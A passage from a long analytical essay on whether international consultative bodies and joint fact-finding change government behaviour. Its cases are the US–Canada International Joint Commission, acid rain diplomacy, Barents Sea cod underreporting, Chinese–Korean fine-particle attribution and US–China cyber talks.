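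Clamen and Macfarlane, one of whom worked for the commission for more than three decades, write of "numerous cases" that broke down along national lines. Their count is looser and includes episodes in which commissioners put national interests first without filing separate reports. By either count, agreement among the six commissioners does not show that a government acted on what they wrote.

Nobody keeps an official count of how many of the commission's recommendations the governments accept. Montana Public Radio's *Report details cross-border water pollution from Canadian coal mines* (2026) repeats the common view that the governments have historically accepted the commission's advice. Clamen and Macfarlane also report an impression that governments act on most of the advice. Schornack and Nevin admit that their evidence is anecdotal and suggest that a graduate student do a full count.

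The commission has had some successes. Its first reference, on Lake of the Woods, led to a treaty in 1925, and its principles for sharing the benefits of dams on the Columbia River preceded another in 1961. It has also had embarrassments. In 1971 the governments asked how to help the residents of Point Roberts, a piece of Washington State that Americans can reach by land only through Canada. The commission's board proposed a vast international park, and the public reaction was so hostile that the commission abandoned the reference in 1977.

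GAO's *International Joint Commission Water Quality Activities Need Greater U.S. Government Support* (1982) found that the United States had no system for replying formally to the commission's reports, which commission officials believed weakened their advice. The report recommended creating one. Such a system would have cost little, and it would also have helped historians, because without a reply there is no record of whether the government accepted, rejected or forgot a recommendation.

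### Why a high success rate would prove little

Even a complete tally would be seriously skewed by selection. Clamen and Macfarlane observe that the governments tend not to use the commission unless they expect a result both can accept.

Suppose two governments have 100 disputes, 50 easy and 50 hard. Without help, they would settle 90% of the easy ones and 20% of the hard ones. They refer 40 easy disputes and 10 hard ones to a forum that contributes nothing. They can still expect to settle 38 of the 50 they referred (76%) and 17 of the 50 they kept back (34%), so the forum appears to have more than doubled the success rate.

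Now suppose the forum doubles the chance of settling a hard dispute to 40%. Only ten hard disputes reach it, so it adds two settlements, and its success rate rises from 76% to 80%. With 57 references, chance could easily produce a gap of that size. A tally would therefore miss a real benefit about as easily as it would show one that doesn't exist.

The governments also choose how much of a dispute to refer. In 1949 they asked about freighters when the main trouble came from factories, and at Trail they asked about damage but not how to cut emissions. The commission can answer a narrow question well while the larger problem continues. The governments negotiated several of the biggest bargains outside the commission, including the final agreements on the St. Lawrence Seaway and the Columbia River.

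Selection may sometimes make the commission seem worse than it is, because a government under pressure from voters can refer a hopeless dispute to look busy. Clamen and Macfarlane do not describe this as the usual pattern, but it is a reason not to assume that selection always makes the commission look better.

Better evidence comes from examining what people in individual cases believed before an inquiry and what they did after it. In Sarnia, the city's leaders neither expected nor wanted the investigation, yet it changed what both countries knew about the source of the pollution. The best comparison would be between similar disputes, only some of which reached the commission, for reasons unrelated to their difficulty. A researcher might compare border disputes in British Columbia, which is usually wary of the commission, with those in Ontario and New York, which tend to welcome it. But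 provinces may be wary because their disputes are harder, in which case difficulty could still explain any difference in outcomes.

### The cost of being a watchdog

The 1972 agreement gave the commission a continuing duty to check on the governments that appointed its members, and the commission received more staff and a regional office. Within a few years, commissioners and officials were exchanging testy public letters about an ice barrier on the St. Marys River and about notification of a power plant in Saskatchewan. The commission's air quality advisory board investigated how an aluminium plant in New York State was affecting cattle on nearby tribal land, then recommended action by both countries. In October 1978 the governments restricted the board to alerting them to problems and stopped it from investigating on its own initiative.

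The two governments also kept the commission out of their work on acid rain. Their last air pollution reference to the commission, on toxic air pollutants around Detroit and Sarnia, ended with a report in 1992. The advisory board became inactive in 2012.

Temby and Munton attribute this to officials who thought the commission had overstepped its authority and who did not want embarrassing reviews of their own promises. Clamen and Macfarlane add an economic reason. In its early decades the commission mostly helped the two countries build dams and use their rivers, but pollution control interfered with industry, and the governments responded by avoiding the commission, cutting its funds and ignoring its recommendations. Both explanations fit the dates. They also suggest that the commission's advice had some force, since governments have little reason to sideline a body that cannot affect them.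 However, a forum whose members depend on governments for every new task has a strong incentive to please them.

### Could other countries copy it?

Clamen and Macfarlane doubt that the model would work elsewhere. Canada and the United States have similar cultures and a long history of dealing with each other, and neither is mainly upstream. According to Pentland and Yuzyk, slightly more than half of their shared waterways flow from Canada into the United States, and the rest flow the other way. A government that ignores its neighbour's complaint about one river can expect trouble over another. In effect, each country has something it can withdraw, which the lake example in the previous section also required. Pentland and Yuzyk say the model would not fit the Nile, which is shared by ten very different countries.

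Schornack and Nevin are more hopeful and think the model might work elsewhere under the right conditions. They attribute its success partly to wealth, plentiful water and having only two parties, which most governments cannot arrange. But they also credit independent study teams, shared data and allowing enough time to reach consensus, practices that other countries can adopt without copying the treaty. Equal votes may be the hardest part to reproduce, because a powerful state has to accept that its commissioners have no more votes than its weaker neighbour's.

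### The commission in 2026

The commission is still working. *Workshops and meetings at the IJC's spring semiannual gathering* (Bunch, 2026) describes its April meeting in Washington with members of 14 standing boards and two study boards, followed by a reception at the State Department. The International Joint Commission's list of commissioners shows three Americans but only two Canadians, which implies a vacant Canadian seat. For 2027, the White House (2026) requested $13.2 million for the American sections of this commission and the International Boundary Commission combined, down from an estimated $18 million in 2026. Staffing would stay at 29, and most of the cut would fall on services bought from outside the government.

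Relations between Canada and the United States have worsened. In May the United States suspended its part in another advisory body the two countries share, the Permanent Joint Board on Defense, which dates from 1940 (Associated Press, *US pauses joint defense effort with Canada that dates to WWII*, 2026). In August, after trade talks broke down, Dempsey's *O Canada* (2026) pointed out that either country can leave the 1909 treaty on a year's notice. Neither has done so. One of the commission's two current studies concerns the St. Mary and Milk rivers, the subject of its other formal split, and the study's board published a draft report for comment in July.

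The second study concerns coal mines in British Columbia's Elk Valley, which leach selenium, an element that harms fish reproduction, into a river system that runs south into Montana and Idaho. Indigenous governments began asking for a reference in 2012. The two federal governments agreed only in March 2024, after years of stalled talks, so this case, at least, was not an easy one when it reached the commission. The terms draw on a proposal developed with the Ktunaxa Nation, whose territory spans the border. According to the International Joint Commission's *Extension Granted to International Elk-Kootenai/y Watershed Study Board* (2026), this was the first time Indigenous peoples had played a key part in shaping a reference.

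The study board released its draft on 30 November 2026. The board estimates that treatment plants capture only about 30% of the polluted runoff (Scott, 2026, *Study*). At four sites on Lake Koocanusa, which straddles the border, 88% of selenium readings from 2019 to 2024 were above Montana's standard. The board warns that a reading above the standard does not in itself prove a legal violation. It recommends, among other measures, consistent water quality rules across the border and an independent science board for the watershed, according to KPAX's *Elk-Kootenai Watershed Study Board releases draft water pollution report*.

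The final report is due on 5 February 2027. The mines' owner, Glencore, wants to extend one of them by decades, and Canadian decisions on that project will come no earlier than late 2028, according to Flathead Beacon's *Elk-Kootenai Study Board Postpones Draft Report on Transboundary Coal Pollution* (2026). Officials in Ottawa and British Columbia should have the board's findings well before then, but they will be free to approve the extension whatever the board finds.

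## Did joint science settle the Canada–US acid rain dispute?

In 1978 Canada and the United States set up the Bilateral Research Consultation Group to study long-range air pollution. The group could coordinate research and exchange results, but it approved no projects, enforced no treaty and had no authority over either government. The governments created it for one problem and did not make it permanent. Even so, it is the closest test in the Canadian–American record of what advice alone can do. The selection effect is also less of a concern than with the International Joint Commission, because acid rain was clearly a hard case. Bankes and Saunders wrote in *Acid Rain* that no other environmental issue between the two countries had seemed so intractable.

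### How the acid crossed the border

Power plants, smelters and vehicles emit sulphur dioxide and nitrogen oxides, which turn into sulphuric and nitric acid in the air or on the ground. On the pH scale of acidity, a drop of one point means ten times as much acid. Ordinary rain in eastern North America has a pH of about 5.6. By 1980 some rain in southern Ontario had a pH of 4.0, which is about forty times as acidic. Vulnerable lakes are in danger once their pH falls to between 5.5 and 5.0, and much of eastern Canada lies on rock that does little to neutralise acid. Hundreds of lakes and streams in Ontario, Nova Scotia and New York's Adirondack mountains lost their fish.

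Roelofs (1993) reports in *United States-Canada Air Quality Agreement* that three to four times as much sulphur dioxide moved from the United States to Canada as in the other direction. American sources caused about half of Canada's sulphur-based acid rain. The United States would also have to pay more to fix the problem, because most of its sulphur came from coal-fired power plants, which were much more expensive to clean up than the metal smelters that were Canada's largest sources.

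At Trail, investigators had studied one smelter in one valley. But acid rain came from hundreds of sources, and the pollution could stay in the air for days before it fell, so nobody could trace a dead lake to a particular chimney.

### What the research group found

Each country had a reason to start talking. An International Joint Commission study had found that a high proportion of the pollutants entering the Great Lakes came from the air, and Canada was planning two power plants just across the border from Montana and Minnesota.

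The commission had recommended a research task force on long-range air pollution, and its advisory boards wanted it to do more on air quality. But officials in both capitals already thought the commission was too independent, and neither government would pay for a larger role. The two governments appointed their own technical working group instead.

The group met in July 1978 and March 1979, then published its first report, essentially a review of existing research. It identified acid rain as the most worrying kind of long-range air pollution and found mounting evidence of serious damage in eastern North America. The report attributed severe summer episodes to moist air from the Gulf of Mexico that stalls over the industrial regions near the border, collects sulphur dioxide, drifts slowly north and drops the acid in showers. The members stressed how much they did not know but called for immediate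 action, particularly fuller studies of whole ecosystems.

The report had quick diplomatic results. In mid-1979 the governments issued a joint statement on cross-border air pollution, and on 5 August 1980 they signed a Memorandum of Intent. In it, they called acid rain an "already serious problem" and promised to start negotiating an agreement by June 1981. Until then, each would use its existing laws to control the pollution. The memorandum required no specific cuts, although Canada had pressed for them. The experts had therefore helped to win a formal admission from the larger polluter within about a year, but that admission required very little action.

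### One body of evidence, two conclusions

The memorandum also set up joint work groups on the effects of acid rain, its movement through the atmosphere, control strategies, costs and legal arrangements. The groups reported to a committee chaired by the two foreign ministries. Robinson, one of the Canadian negotiators, later said the hope was that if both governments accepted a common set of scientific conclusions, they would have only timing and cost to argue about.

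Ronald Reagan became president in January 1981, before the groups had finished. His administration gave the environment a lower priority and considered the science of acid rain inconclusive. In a speech in October 1982, Robinson accused American officials of blocking the work on control strategies, reassigning scientists and rewriting drafts that experts from both countries had largely agreed on. One work group had three American chairmen in succession. This is a negotiator's account, given during the dispute, but the final reports do split along national lines.

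The group studying effects agreed that acid deposition had damaged sensitive waters in both countries, and that cutting sulphur in some areas would reduce further damage and eventually let the waters recover. The Canadian members then proposed a limit of 20 kilograms of sulphate per hectare per year. The American members replied that scientists did not understand soils, land use and water chemistry well enough to calculate any limit.

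The Canadian limit mattered because meeting it would cost money. The *Review and Assessment of the Canada US AQA* (2024), a joint review by the US Environmental Protection Agency and its Canadian counterpart, reports that even in 1990, rain was depositing more than 26 kilograms per hectare over a large area of eastern North America. Meeting the limit there would have required cutting deposition by at least 23%. If deposition falls roughly in proportion to emissions, as Canadian reviewers believed, much of that reduction would have had to come from American power plants.

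According to Robinson, the work group had generally accepted the 20-kilogram figure before its American members backed away from it. If he was right, joint fact-finding had persuaded the scientists, but the official findings did not reflect their agreement.

The United States then insisted that each country arrange its own peer review. The Royal Society of Canada chose experts from Canada, the United States, Denmark and Sweden, while the White House science office chose only Americans. The Canadian panel thought the proposed limit was, if anything, too lax, and called for prompt action by both governments. The American panel was more cautious but accepted that acid rain was a real problem and suggested starting with the most economical measures. Neither panel advised waiting until the science was complete. The Reagan administration nevertheless kept to its policy of more research before any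 expensive controls, so the remaining scientific uncertainty cannot fully explain the delay.

Formal negotiations began in the autumn of 1981. In February 1982 Canada offered to halve its sulphur dioxide emissions if the United States took parallel action. The Americans rejected the offer in June, and the talks stopped.

### From deadlock to treaty

Canada went ahead without an American promise. By 1985 it had a programme to halve sulphur dioxide emissions in its seven easternmost provinces from 1980 levels by 1994. It also tightened its car exhaust standards.

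In 1985 Reagan and Prime Minister Brian Mulroney each appointed a special envoy. Drew Lewis, a former US transportation secretary, and William Davis, a former premier of Ontario, reported in 1986 that acid rain was a serious cross-border problem. They called for a $5 billion American programme to develop cleaner ways of burning coal. Reagan asked Congress for the money, but the Canadians argued that a request alone did not carry out the envoys' recommendations. No new limits on American emissions followed.

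Ontario and New York also went to court in the United States. Section 115 of the US Clean Air Act allows the Environmental Protection Agency to make states control pollution that endangers people in another country. A week before Reagan took office, the agency's head, Douglas Costle, had concluded that American emissions were harming Canada. His conclusion could have given a scientific finding legal force, but in 1986 a federal appeals court held it invalid because he had not followed the required procedure for public notice and comment. In 1990 the same court declined to order new findings, reasoning that they would serve no purpose until the agency was ready to identify specific sources in specific states. Scientists could not easily trace acid rain to its sources that precisely.

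The deadlock ended after George H. W. Bush became president in 1989. The Clean Air Act Amendments of 1990 aimed to cut annual sulphur dioxide emissions by 10 million tons from their 1980 level, and permanently capped power companies' emissions at 8.95 million tons a year. A plant needed an allowance for each ton it emitted and could sell any it did not use, so plants that could cut emissions cheaply had a reason to cut more than their share. The first limits applied to the 110 highest-emitting plants from 1995, and nearly all the others followed in 2000.

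The two countries signed the Air Quality Agreement on 13 March 1991. The United States promised to carry out the controls in its new law. Canada promised to keep its eastern emissions at or below 2.3 million metric tons a year, the target it had already set itself, and added a national cap of 3.2 million from 2000.

### How the Air Quality Committee works

The agreement is a legally binding treaty, but the Air Quality Committee that oversees it is a consultative body. The US State Department and Canada's environment ministry chair it together, and state and provincial officials take part, according to *US Canada AQA Overview*. One of its two subcommittees tracks pollution programmes and emissions, and the other coordinates the science. The committee first met in Washington in November 1991.

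It publishes a progress report every two years. The International Joint Commission has the minor job of collecting public comments, and it received only four on the 2012 report and three on the 2014 report. No independent body checks the reports. In *The International Joint Commission and Air Pollution*, Temby and Munton recall that one of them had called the reports binational "collusion", because both governments wanted to avoid embarrassment over their own promises. The treaty calls for a full review every five years unless the governments agree otherwise. After the 2012 review, they did not publish another until 2024.

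Each government must assess projects likely to cause significant cross-border pollution and notify the other in advance. Since 1994 they have told each other about particular sources of pollution within 100 miles of the border. Consultations must begin within 30 days of a request, and negotiations over a dispute must start within 90 days unless both sides agree to wait. If negotiations fail, the governments must look for another way to settle the dispute, but neither has to accept a binding ruling.

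In December 2000 the two countries added an Ozone Annex, which committed both to reduce the pollutants that form ground-level ozone, a main component of smog. These pollutants are nitrogen oxides and vapours given off by fuels, paints and solvents. Between 2001 and 2020, annual ozone levels in the border region fell by 21% in Canada and 26% in the United States, according to the Government of Canada's *Canada-United States Air Quality Agreement*. Domestic air quality programmes contributed to the fall, so the annex accounts for at most part of it.

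### The case for domestic law and politics

From 1990 to 2020, sulphur dioxide emissions fell by 78% in Canada and 92% in the United States. This made rain much cleaner. The amount of sulphate it deposited at monitoring stations in the eastern parts of both countries fell by 69% between 1989 and 2016.

The limits in the agreement cannot explain most of this. Canada emitted about 0.65 million metric tons of sulphur dioxide in 2020, some 80% below its national cap. The 2024 review's figures imply that it emitted about 3.05 million in 1990. That would put it under the cap before it signed, although an estimate at the time was 3.5 million. American power plants emitted roughly 0.8 million tons in 2020, less than a tenth of their cap.

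EPA and its Canadian counterpart credit many domestic causes for the fall in emissions. In the United States these include the 1990 law, later rules to protect states downwind of power plants, a 2015 rule on mercury and other toxic pollutants, and a switch to cleaner fuels. In Canada, four major smelters closed, others installed better equipment, and power companies burned less coal and heavy oil. Governments and companies had reasons unrelated to the other country for making many of these changes.

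The order of events also suggests that joint science did not settle the dispute. The main scientific claims were available by 1983, but the United States limited emissions only after a change of president, and it did so by domestic law before it signed the treaty with Canada. Acid rain was also killing fish in New York, so Congress would have had a reason to act even if Canada had never complained.

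Canada's main bargaining chip was its offer to halve emissions, but by 1985 it had committed to most of that cut on its own. The United States still adopted deep cuts five years later. It is very unlikely to have done so in exchange for Canadian restraint that it was already getting.

### The case for the shared findings

The best argument for consultation is that it kept acid rain on the agenda during a hostile administration. By 1980 the United States had joined in a statement that acid rain was serious. The envoys then got a president who opposed new controls to endorse the same conclusion and ask Congress for $5 billion, though he faced no penalty for refusing. Canada later lobbied heavily for the acid rain provisions of the 1990 law, in which Congress recognised a problem of "international significance". Canada was probably harder to dismiss because it could cite joint findings as well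 as its own.

Canada's own programme also fits the theory that experts can change what a government wants, because it was costly and Canada adopted it without any American threat. But Canada also had to protect its lakes from its own smelters, and it could hardly demand cuts from the United States without making some itself.

The bilateral group was far from the only source of knowledge, which is a difficulty for this side. Scandinavian scientists had been worried about acid rain since the 1960s, and Canada benefited greatly from their work. American researchers could study damaged lakes in their own country. Even if science persuaded Congress, the joint reports may have supplied only a small part of that science.

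Without bilateral talks, the United States would probably still have passed an acid rain law in about 1990, and Canada would probably still have cleaned up its smelters, though perhaps more slowly. The notices about pollution sources near the border and the shared progress reports would probably not exist, and there would have been no treaty to add the Ozone Annex to. The talks may also have sped up the American timetable. Moving the whole timetable forward by one year would have kept about 10 million tons of sulphur dioxide out of the air, nearly two years of Canada's emissions in the early 1980s. There is no direct evidence that the talks had this effect, but even an influence too small to notice in the final totals could have been valuable.

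The joint experts could establish that a problem existed, but they could not break the decade of deadlock by making the United States pay most of the cost when Canada suffered most of the cross-border harm. Once the United States had admitted the problem, the dispute moved to how much to cut emissions, where the science was weaker. Canada had no easy way to retaliate. Bankes and Saunders suggest that a more neutral body, such as the International Joint Commission, might have kept politics out of the scientific work, but they warn that the dispute could have politicised the commission and damaged its work on other problems.

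Fine particles, which can travel long distances and seriously harm health, offer a later test of the same idea. A joint assessment in 2004 found that the cross-border flow could be large enough to keep either country from meeting its air quality standards. The governments' 2012 review suggested extending the agreement to cover particles. According to Le Journal de Joliette's *Qualité de l'air*, a joint report in 2013 traced more than 80% of the fine particles in Windsor's air to the United States. The 2024 review found that these particles did more harm to health in Canada than cross-border ozone did, and again recommended updating the agreement. Two decades after the 2004 assessment, the agreement still has no annex on fine particles.

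### The committee in 2025 and 2026

The treaty remains in force. *Canada's International Engagement on Transboundary Air Pollution and Short-Lived Climate Pollutants* (de Kerckhove, 2026), a June 2026 presentation for Canada's environment ministry, listed the Ozone Annex among the country's current commitments. It covered more than a dozen international bodies and programmes but did not mention the Air Quality Committee. The latest progress report on the Canadian government's website is a combined edition for 2020 and 2022, and neither government appears to have announced a committee meeting in 2025 or 2026. Officials may still be meeting quietly, but regular public reporting seems to have lapsed.

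A new dispute over air pollution has gone directly to the two countries' leaders. In July 2026, as smoke from Canadian wildfires covered much of the Midwest and East, President Trump threatened to raise tariffs on Canada, according to CBS News' *Trump threatens Canada with higher tariffs over wildfire smoke* (2026). He blamed Canada for neglecting its forests. Prime Minister Mark Carney had told reporters the day before that every country, including the United States, was responsible for fighting climate change, according to IBTimes UK's *Trump Wildfire Smoke Tariff Threat Means Americans Could Pay Twice*. The two leaders discussed the smoke that Sunday. The 1991 agreement covers pollution that people cause "directly or indirectly", so the committee's scientists could reasonably examine how much of the smoke better forest management would have prevented.

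## What happens when one side can hide what it does?

Canada and the United States argued about acid rain for a decade, but neither could hide its power stations. Other governments have had to consult about conduct that one side concealed, or about harm whose source they disputed. Russian ships underreported their cod catches in the Barents Sea. China and South Korea disagreed about the source of Seoul's air pollution, and China denied that its army was stealing American companies' secrets.

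### Unreported cod in the Barents Sea

Norway and Russia share the cod of the Barents Sea, and each year the Joint Norwegian–Russian Fisheries Commission agrees on how much their fleets may catch. Although the commission does more than advise, the two countries' own authorities police the quotas. As in a purely consultative body, each government therefore depends heavily on the other's reports to learn whether the other fleet is keeping to its share.

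After the Soviet Union broke up, Russian trawlers began landing fish in Norway instead of at home, where Russian officials could have counted it. The two countries agreed to exchange catch data, so Norwegian officials could tell the Russians what each ship had landed. In the late 1990s Russian ships began transferring frozen fish to transport ships bound for third countries. The data exchange continued, but neither government's port officials saw this fish.

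Researchers had to estimate the missing catch indirectly, using a method described in Aanes, Nedreaas and Ulvatn's *Estimation of total retained catch based on frequency of fishing trips*. They had records of individual trips by fishing and transport vessels, and for some trips the coastguard had recorded how much cod and haddock was on board. They multiplied the average amount per trip by the number of trips each vessel made in a year. If a ship made ten trips and carried an average of 400 tonnes of cod on the trips with full records, its catch for the year would be about 4,000 tonnes. If the official figure was 3,000 tonnes, the other 1,000 probably went unreported.

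The International Council for the Exploration of the Sea (ICES), an intergovernmental scientific body, accepted this method. For 2002 to 2008, ICES used it to add 15,000 to 166,000 tonnes a year to the official landings, an increase of 3 to 35%.

Norway's fisheries directorate estimated the overfishing at about 100,000 tonnes a year from 2002 to 2005 and only 15,000 tonnes in 2008, according to BarentsObserver's *Overfishing down 84 percent*. The minister announced that the Norwegian authorities had detected none in 2009 (The Fish Site, *Combating Illegal Fishing*). The highest ICES figure is well above the directorate's, so the size of the peak is uncertain by tens of thousands of tonnes, but that is too little to explain the decline. The conservation group WWF (2008) valued the illegal catch of 2005 at €225 million, in a fishery with a legal catch of around 450,000 tonnes a year.

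Russian officials disputed the Norwegian estimates. The method has a weak point because it treats the trips with complete records as a random sample. The average will be too high if coastguard officers prefer to board ships that look heavily laden, and too low if captains with something to hide avoid the patrols. Norway also had an interest in the result because its own fleet fishes the same stock, so approval from ICES made the numbers more credible than Norwegian officials could have made them alone.

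The commission later did the analysis itself, using satellite tracking and catch data. It found no overfishing in 2012, the fourth such year in a row, according to the Norwegian government's *Winning the war on illegal fishing in the Barents Sea* (2013). This was an advance in joint fact-finding, although two governments can agree on a method more easily when the result embarrasses neither of them.

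### What stopped the overfishing

Ships that hid their catch at sea still had to land it in a port. Stokke (2010), in *Barents Sea Fisheries*, traces how port controls grew from individual states' refusals to accept fish caught outside the quotas into a shared scheme under the North-East Atlantic Fisheries Commission, a regional body. Under that scheme, a port lets a foreign ship land frozen fish only after the ship's own government confirms that the ship had a quota for the catch. Captains could therefore no longer avoid checks just by landing their fish outside Norway.

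The port scheme resembles the rule on tankers' ballast tanks, which also worked because officials in port could check compliance and impose a penalty on the spot. But the scheme began only in May 2007, and by April 2008 WWF was reporting that illegal landings had fallen by more than half since 2005. Governments had also banned transfers to vessels flying flags of convenience (those of countries with lax rules) and signed bilateral port agreements, and seafood companies had taken voluntary steps. Because these measures came within a few years of each other, nobody can say with much confidence how many tonnes each one saved.

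The commission probably helped, because port officials needed answers from the Russian authorities, who had worked with their Norwegian counterparts for years. The Russian government also had its own reasons to cooperate. As Stokke points out, illegal fishing took money from honest fishers and endangered the stock. The captains were hiding fish from both governments, so better evidence could help both.

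### The commission since 2022

ICES suspended Russia's participation after the 2022 invasion of Ukraine. Norwegian and Russian scientists now assess the cod in their own joint working group, without ICES, the outside body that had accepted the estimates of illegal fishing.

Their advice feeds into a quota rule the commission has adopted. When the spawning stock (the fish old enough to breed) falls below 460,000 tonnes, the rule reduces the target fishing pressure in proportion. JRN-AFWG's *Northeast Arctic cod (ICES subareas 1 and 2)*, the group's advice for 2026, forecast a spawning stock of about 325,000 tonnes, so the rule sets the target at about 71% of its normal level. The group advised a catch of no more than 269,440 tonnes. A formula leaves the two governments less to bargain over, but it can produce the wrong quota if the catch or survey data are wrong.

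Some of the cross-checks on those data have weakened. According to JRN-AFWG (2024), Norwegian ships did not enter the Russian zone for the joint winter surveys from 2021 to 2024, so the scientists relied on Russian ships there. The two countries used to exchange otoliths, small ear bones with growth rings, to check that their experts assigned the same ages to the same fish. The experts agreed 87.7% of the time in the 2017–2018 exchange, but as of the 2024 report, the countries had not exchanged otoliths from 2019 to 2023. Norway still had some evidence of its own, because its coastguard measured fish aboard Russian vessels in 2023. The scientists used these measurements to estimate the ages of the fish in Russian catches.

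But the coastguard's reach is limited. Kåre Heggebø, chair of the Norwegian Fishermen's Association, told High North News that Russian vessels were registering much smaller catches in Norwegian waters than before. He hoped the cause was a shortage of fish, which his own members had also noticed, and not false reporting. He also worried that more cod fishing might move into the Russian zone, where Norway would find it harder to check.

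The two governments still reach agreements. They settled the 2026 quotas in December 2025 after difficult talks, which were affected by the listing of two Russian fishing companies, according to the Norwegian Ministry of Industry, Commerce and Fisheries' *Norwegian-Russian Fisheries Agreement for 2026* (2025). Moscow has warned that the cooperation could collapse if Norway closes all its ports to Russian fishermen. In The Barents Observer's *United in cod. Oslo and Moscow safeguard fishery cooperation*, the fisheries researcher Geir Hønneland sees no economic reason for Russia to leave. The Norwegian Institute of International Affairs (NUPI) thinks the agreement shows how much Russia values the arrangement, partly as a way to keep the European Union out of managing the stock. But NUPI also sees a large risk that the cooperation will gradually lose its substance. The missing otoliths are a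 small example of what that could look like.

### Whose pollution is over Seoul?

Fine particles known as PM2.5, which are at most 2.5 micrometres wide, can drift from China to South Korea and Japan. Monitors in Seoul can measure how much PM2.5 is in the air, but not how much would be there without China's emissions. The dispute is therefore mainly about cause rather than concealment, although emissions that a government fails to count could still distort estimates of where the pollution comes from.

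Experts from the three countries began meeting in 1996 to build a common understanding of the problem, and they started joint research in 2000. They first worked on sulphur, then added nitrogen compounds, and turned to fine particles only in the 2013 to 2017 stage. The report on that stage, by the Long-range Transboundary Air Pollutants (LTP) Project (2019), was their first joint summary report for the three environment ministers.

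Each country supplied an estimate of its own emissions, and the researchers merged these into one inventory. The Chinese data were for 2017 and the Korean and Japanese data for 2015. The three teams then simulated 2017 air quality in twelve cities. The Chinese team used the chemistry model CAMx, and the other two used CMAQ. The combined annual averages were as follows.

| Where the particles were | From China | From South Korea | From Japan | Remainder |
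|---|---|---|---|---|
| Major Chinese cities | 91.0% | 1.9% | 0.8% | 6.3% |
| Major South Korean cities | 32.1% | 51.2% | 1.5% | 15.2% |
| Major Japanese cities | 24.6% | 8.2% | 55.4% | 11.8% |

The teams described their separate results as "quite similar with some exceptions", but the summary gives only the combined figures, so readers can't tell how large the exceptions were. Two honest teams can get different shares from the same emissions because models treat weather and chemistry differently. This model also divided the region coarsely, into squares 36 kilometres across, each more than twice the area of Seoul.

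Modellers can also define a country's share of the pollution in more than one way. They can remove its emissions from the simulation and see how much the pollution falls, or label the emissions and follow them through the simulation. The two methods can give different results because many particles form from gases that react in the air. For example, a particle might form when nitrogen oxides from China combine with ammonia from South Korea. The particle needs both gases, so the first method could attribute all of it to each country. Labelling would divide it between them by a convention the modeller chose, and better data would not settle which convention is fair.

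China's estimated contribution also depends on the period measured. Kazinform's *32% of S. Korea's ultrafine dust comes from China* reported that the contribution rises sharply from December to March, and that a separate South Korean study had put it at 70% during periods of heavy pollution. But the joint summary described local emissions as dominant even on polluted days. The agreed annual average therefore did little to settle the dispute over those days, when people in Seoul were most likely to complain.

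### What the 2019 findings changed

China and South Korea both accepted a joint report with findings uncomfortable for each. It attributed almost a third of the fine particles in South Korean cities to Chinese emissions and about half to South Korean sources. An editorial in the South Korean newspaper Kyunghyang Shinmun welcomed the report as the first time China had acknowledged its part. Dahe.cn (2019), a Chinese news site, reported the same summary but put more emphasis on falling pollution and the dominance of local sources. Both accounts were accurate, so each public could find support for what it already believed.

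There is little sign that the findings caused China to cut its emissions. Average PM2.5 in 338 Chinese cities fell by about 22% between 2015 and 2018, before the summary came out. China also had a strong domestic reason to act, since its own people breathed most of its pollution. Earlier, unpublished stages of the research might have encouraged Chinese officials, but the timing gives no reason to think the effect was large.

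The three governments also compared policies in a separate forum, the Tripartite Policy Dialogue on Air Pollution, which produced its *Air Quality Policy Report* (2019) the same month. Scientists from the joint project continued to compare their models. Kim, Meng and colleagues presented simulations for the whole of 2013 in *Comparative Numerical Study of PM2.5 in Exit-and-Entrance Areas Associated with Transboundary Transport* (2021). None of this obliged China to make a particular emissions cut for South Korea's benefit.

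The project is a weak check on concealment because all three teams used the same emissions inventory. If a government had left out some of its factories, all three models would have shared the error, and their agreement would have been falsely reassuring. Independent measurements can help find such gaps. The models predicted somewhat less pollution than instruments recorded, which might mean that some emissions were missing from the inventory or, as the researchers acknowledged, that the models had the chemistry or weather wrong. To tell which, South Korea would need evidence about Chinese emissions from outside the Chinese inventory, such as satellite readings. Monitoring stations on its west coast measure the pollution that arrives but cannot by themselves identify its source.

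### Cyber theft between the United States and China

American officials had complained for years that Chinese hackers were stealing companies' trade secrets. In February 2013 the security company Mandiant published evidence tying one group of hackers to Unit 61398 of the Chinese army. Mandiant had found the group's activity at 141 companies in 20 industries, according to Morrison (2019), *China's Compliance with Certain Commitments on Intellectual Property*, a memorandum for the US Senate.

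Mandiant's report gave the US government something it could discuss in public without revealing its own intelligence sources. But China could soon respond by pointing to Edward Snowden's leaks about American surveillance. The Arms Control Association's *U.S., China Meet on Cybersecurity* reports that a new working group on cybersecurity, with civilian and military officials from both countries, first met on 8 July 2013, and that a senior American official called the talks constructive.

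The group lasted less than a year. On 19 May 2014 the US Justice Department announced charges against five Chinese officers for hacking American companies and a labour union, and China at once suspended the group. In *China Reacts Strongly to US Announcement of Indictment Against Chinese Personnel* (2014), the spokesman for China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs denied that the government or army had ever stolen trade secrets by computer and accused the United States of large-scale hacking. *U.S. seeks resumption of cyber talks with China* (Pennington, 2014) reported that a month later American officials wanted to resume the talks.

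The two governments also disagreed about what counted as wrongdoing. The United States considered political and military spying normal but theft to benefit companies unacceptable. In June 2014, a Chinese vice foreign minister rejected this distinction as a double standard, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Top Five Cyber Policy Developments 2014*.

China changed its public position under pressure in 2015. In April, President Obama authorised sanctions for serious hacking. Shortly before President Xi Jinping's state visit in September, the press reported that the first sanctions might be imminent. China sent a senior delegation to Washington for four days of talks. On 25 September, the two presidents promised that neither government would "conduct or knowingly support" the theft of intellectual property by computer to give companies a competitive advantage. They also set up a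 hotline and a high-level dialogue that would meet twice a year. Each government promised timely answers when the other asked about malicious activity.

Officials met for the dialogue in December 2015 and twice in 2016. At the first meeting, they agreed on guidelines for requesting help and responding to requests. The Trump administration held another round in October 2017, but Morrison thinks the trade dispute that followed may have ended the talks.

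### Did the 2015 promise work?

Security companies saw a sharp fall in Chinese hacking. FireEye's *Redline Drawn* (2016) examined 262 break-ins by 72 groups that the company believed were based in China or served Chinese interests. Of the break-ins, 182 affected American networks. The number of active break-ins fell from more than 70 in April 2014 to fewer than five in May 2016, according to FCW's *Chinese cyber espionage drops steadily, report says* (2016). Because a single break-in can stay active for months, a count of 70 in one month is compatible with a total of 262 over more than three years.

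The decline began in mid-2014, while the working group was suspended and more than a year before the presidents' promise. Lawfare, a legal affairs site, read FireEye's chart as showing fewer than ten active break-ins a month from autumn 2015. The new dialogue first met that December, so it cannot have caused most of the decline, though it may have helped to keep the numbers low.

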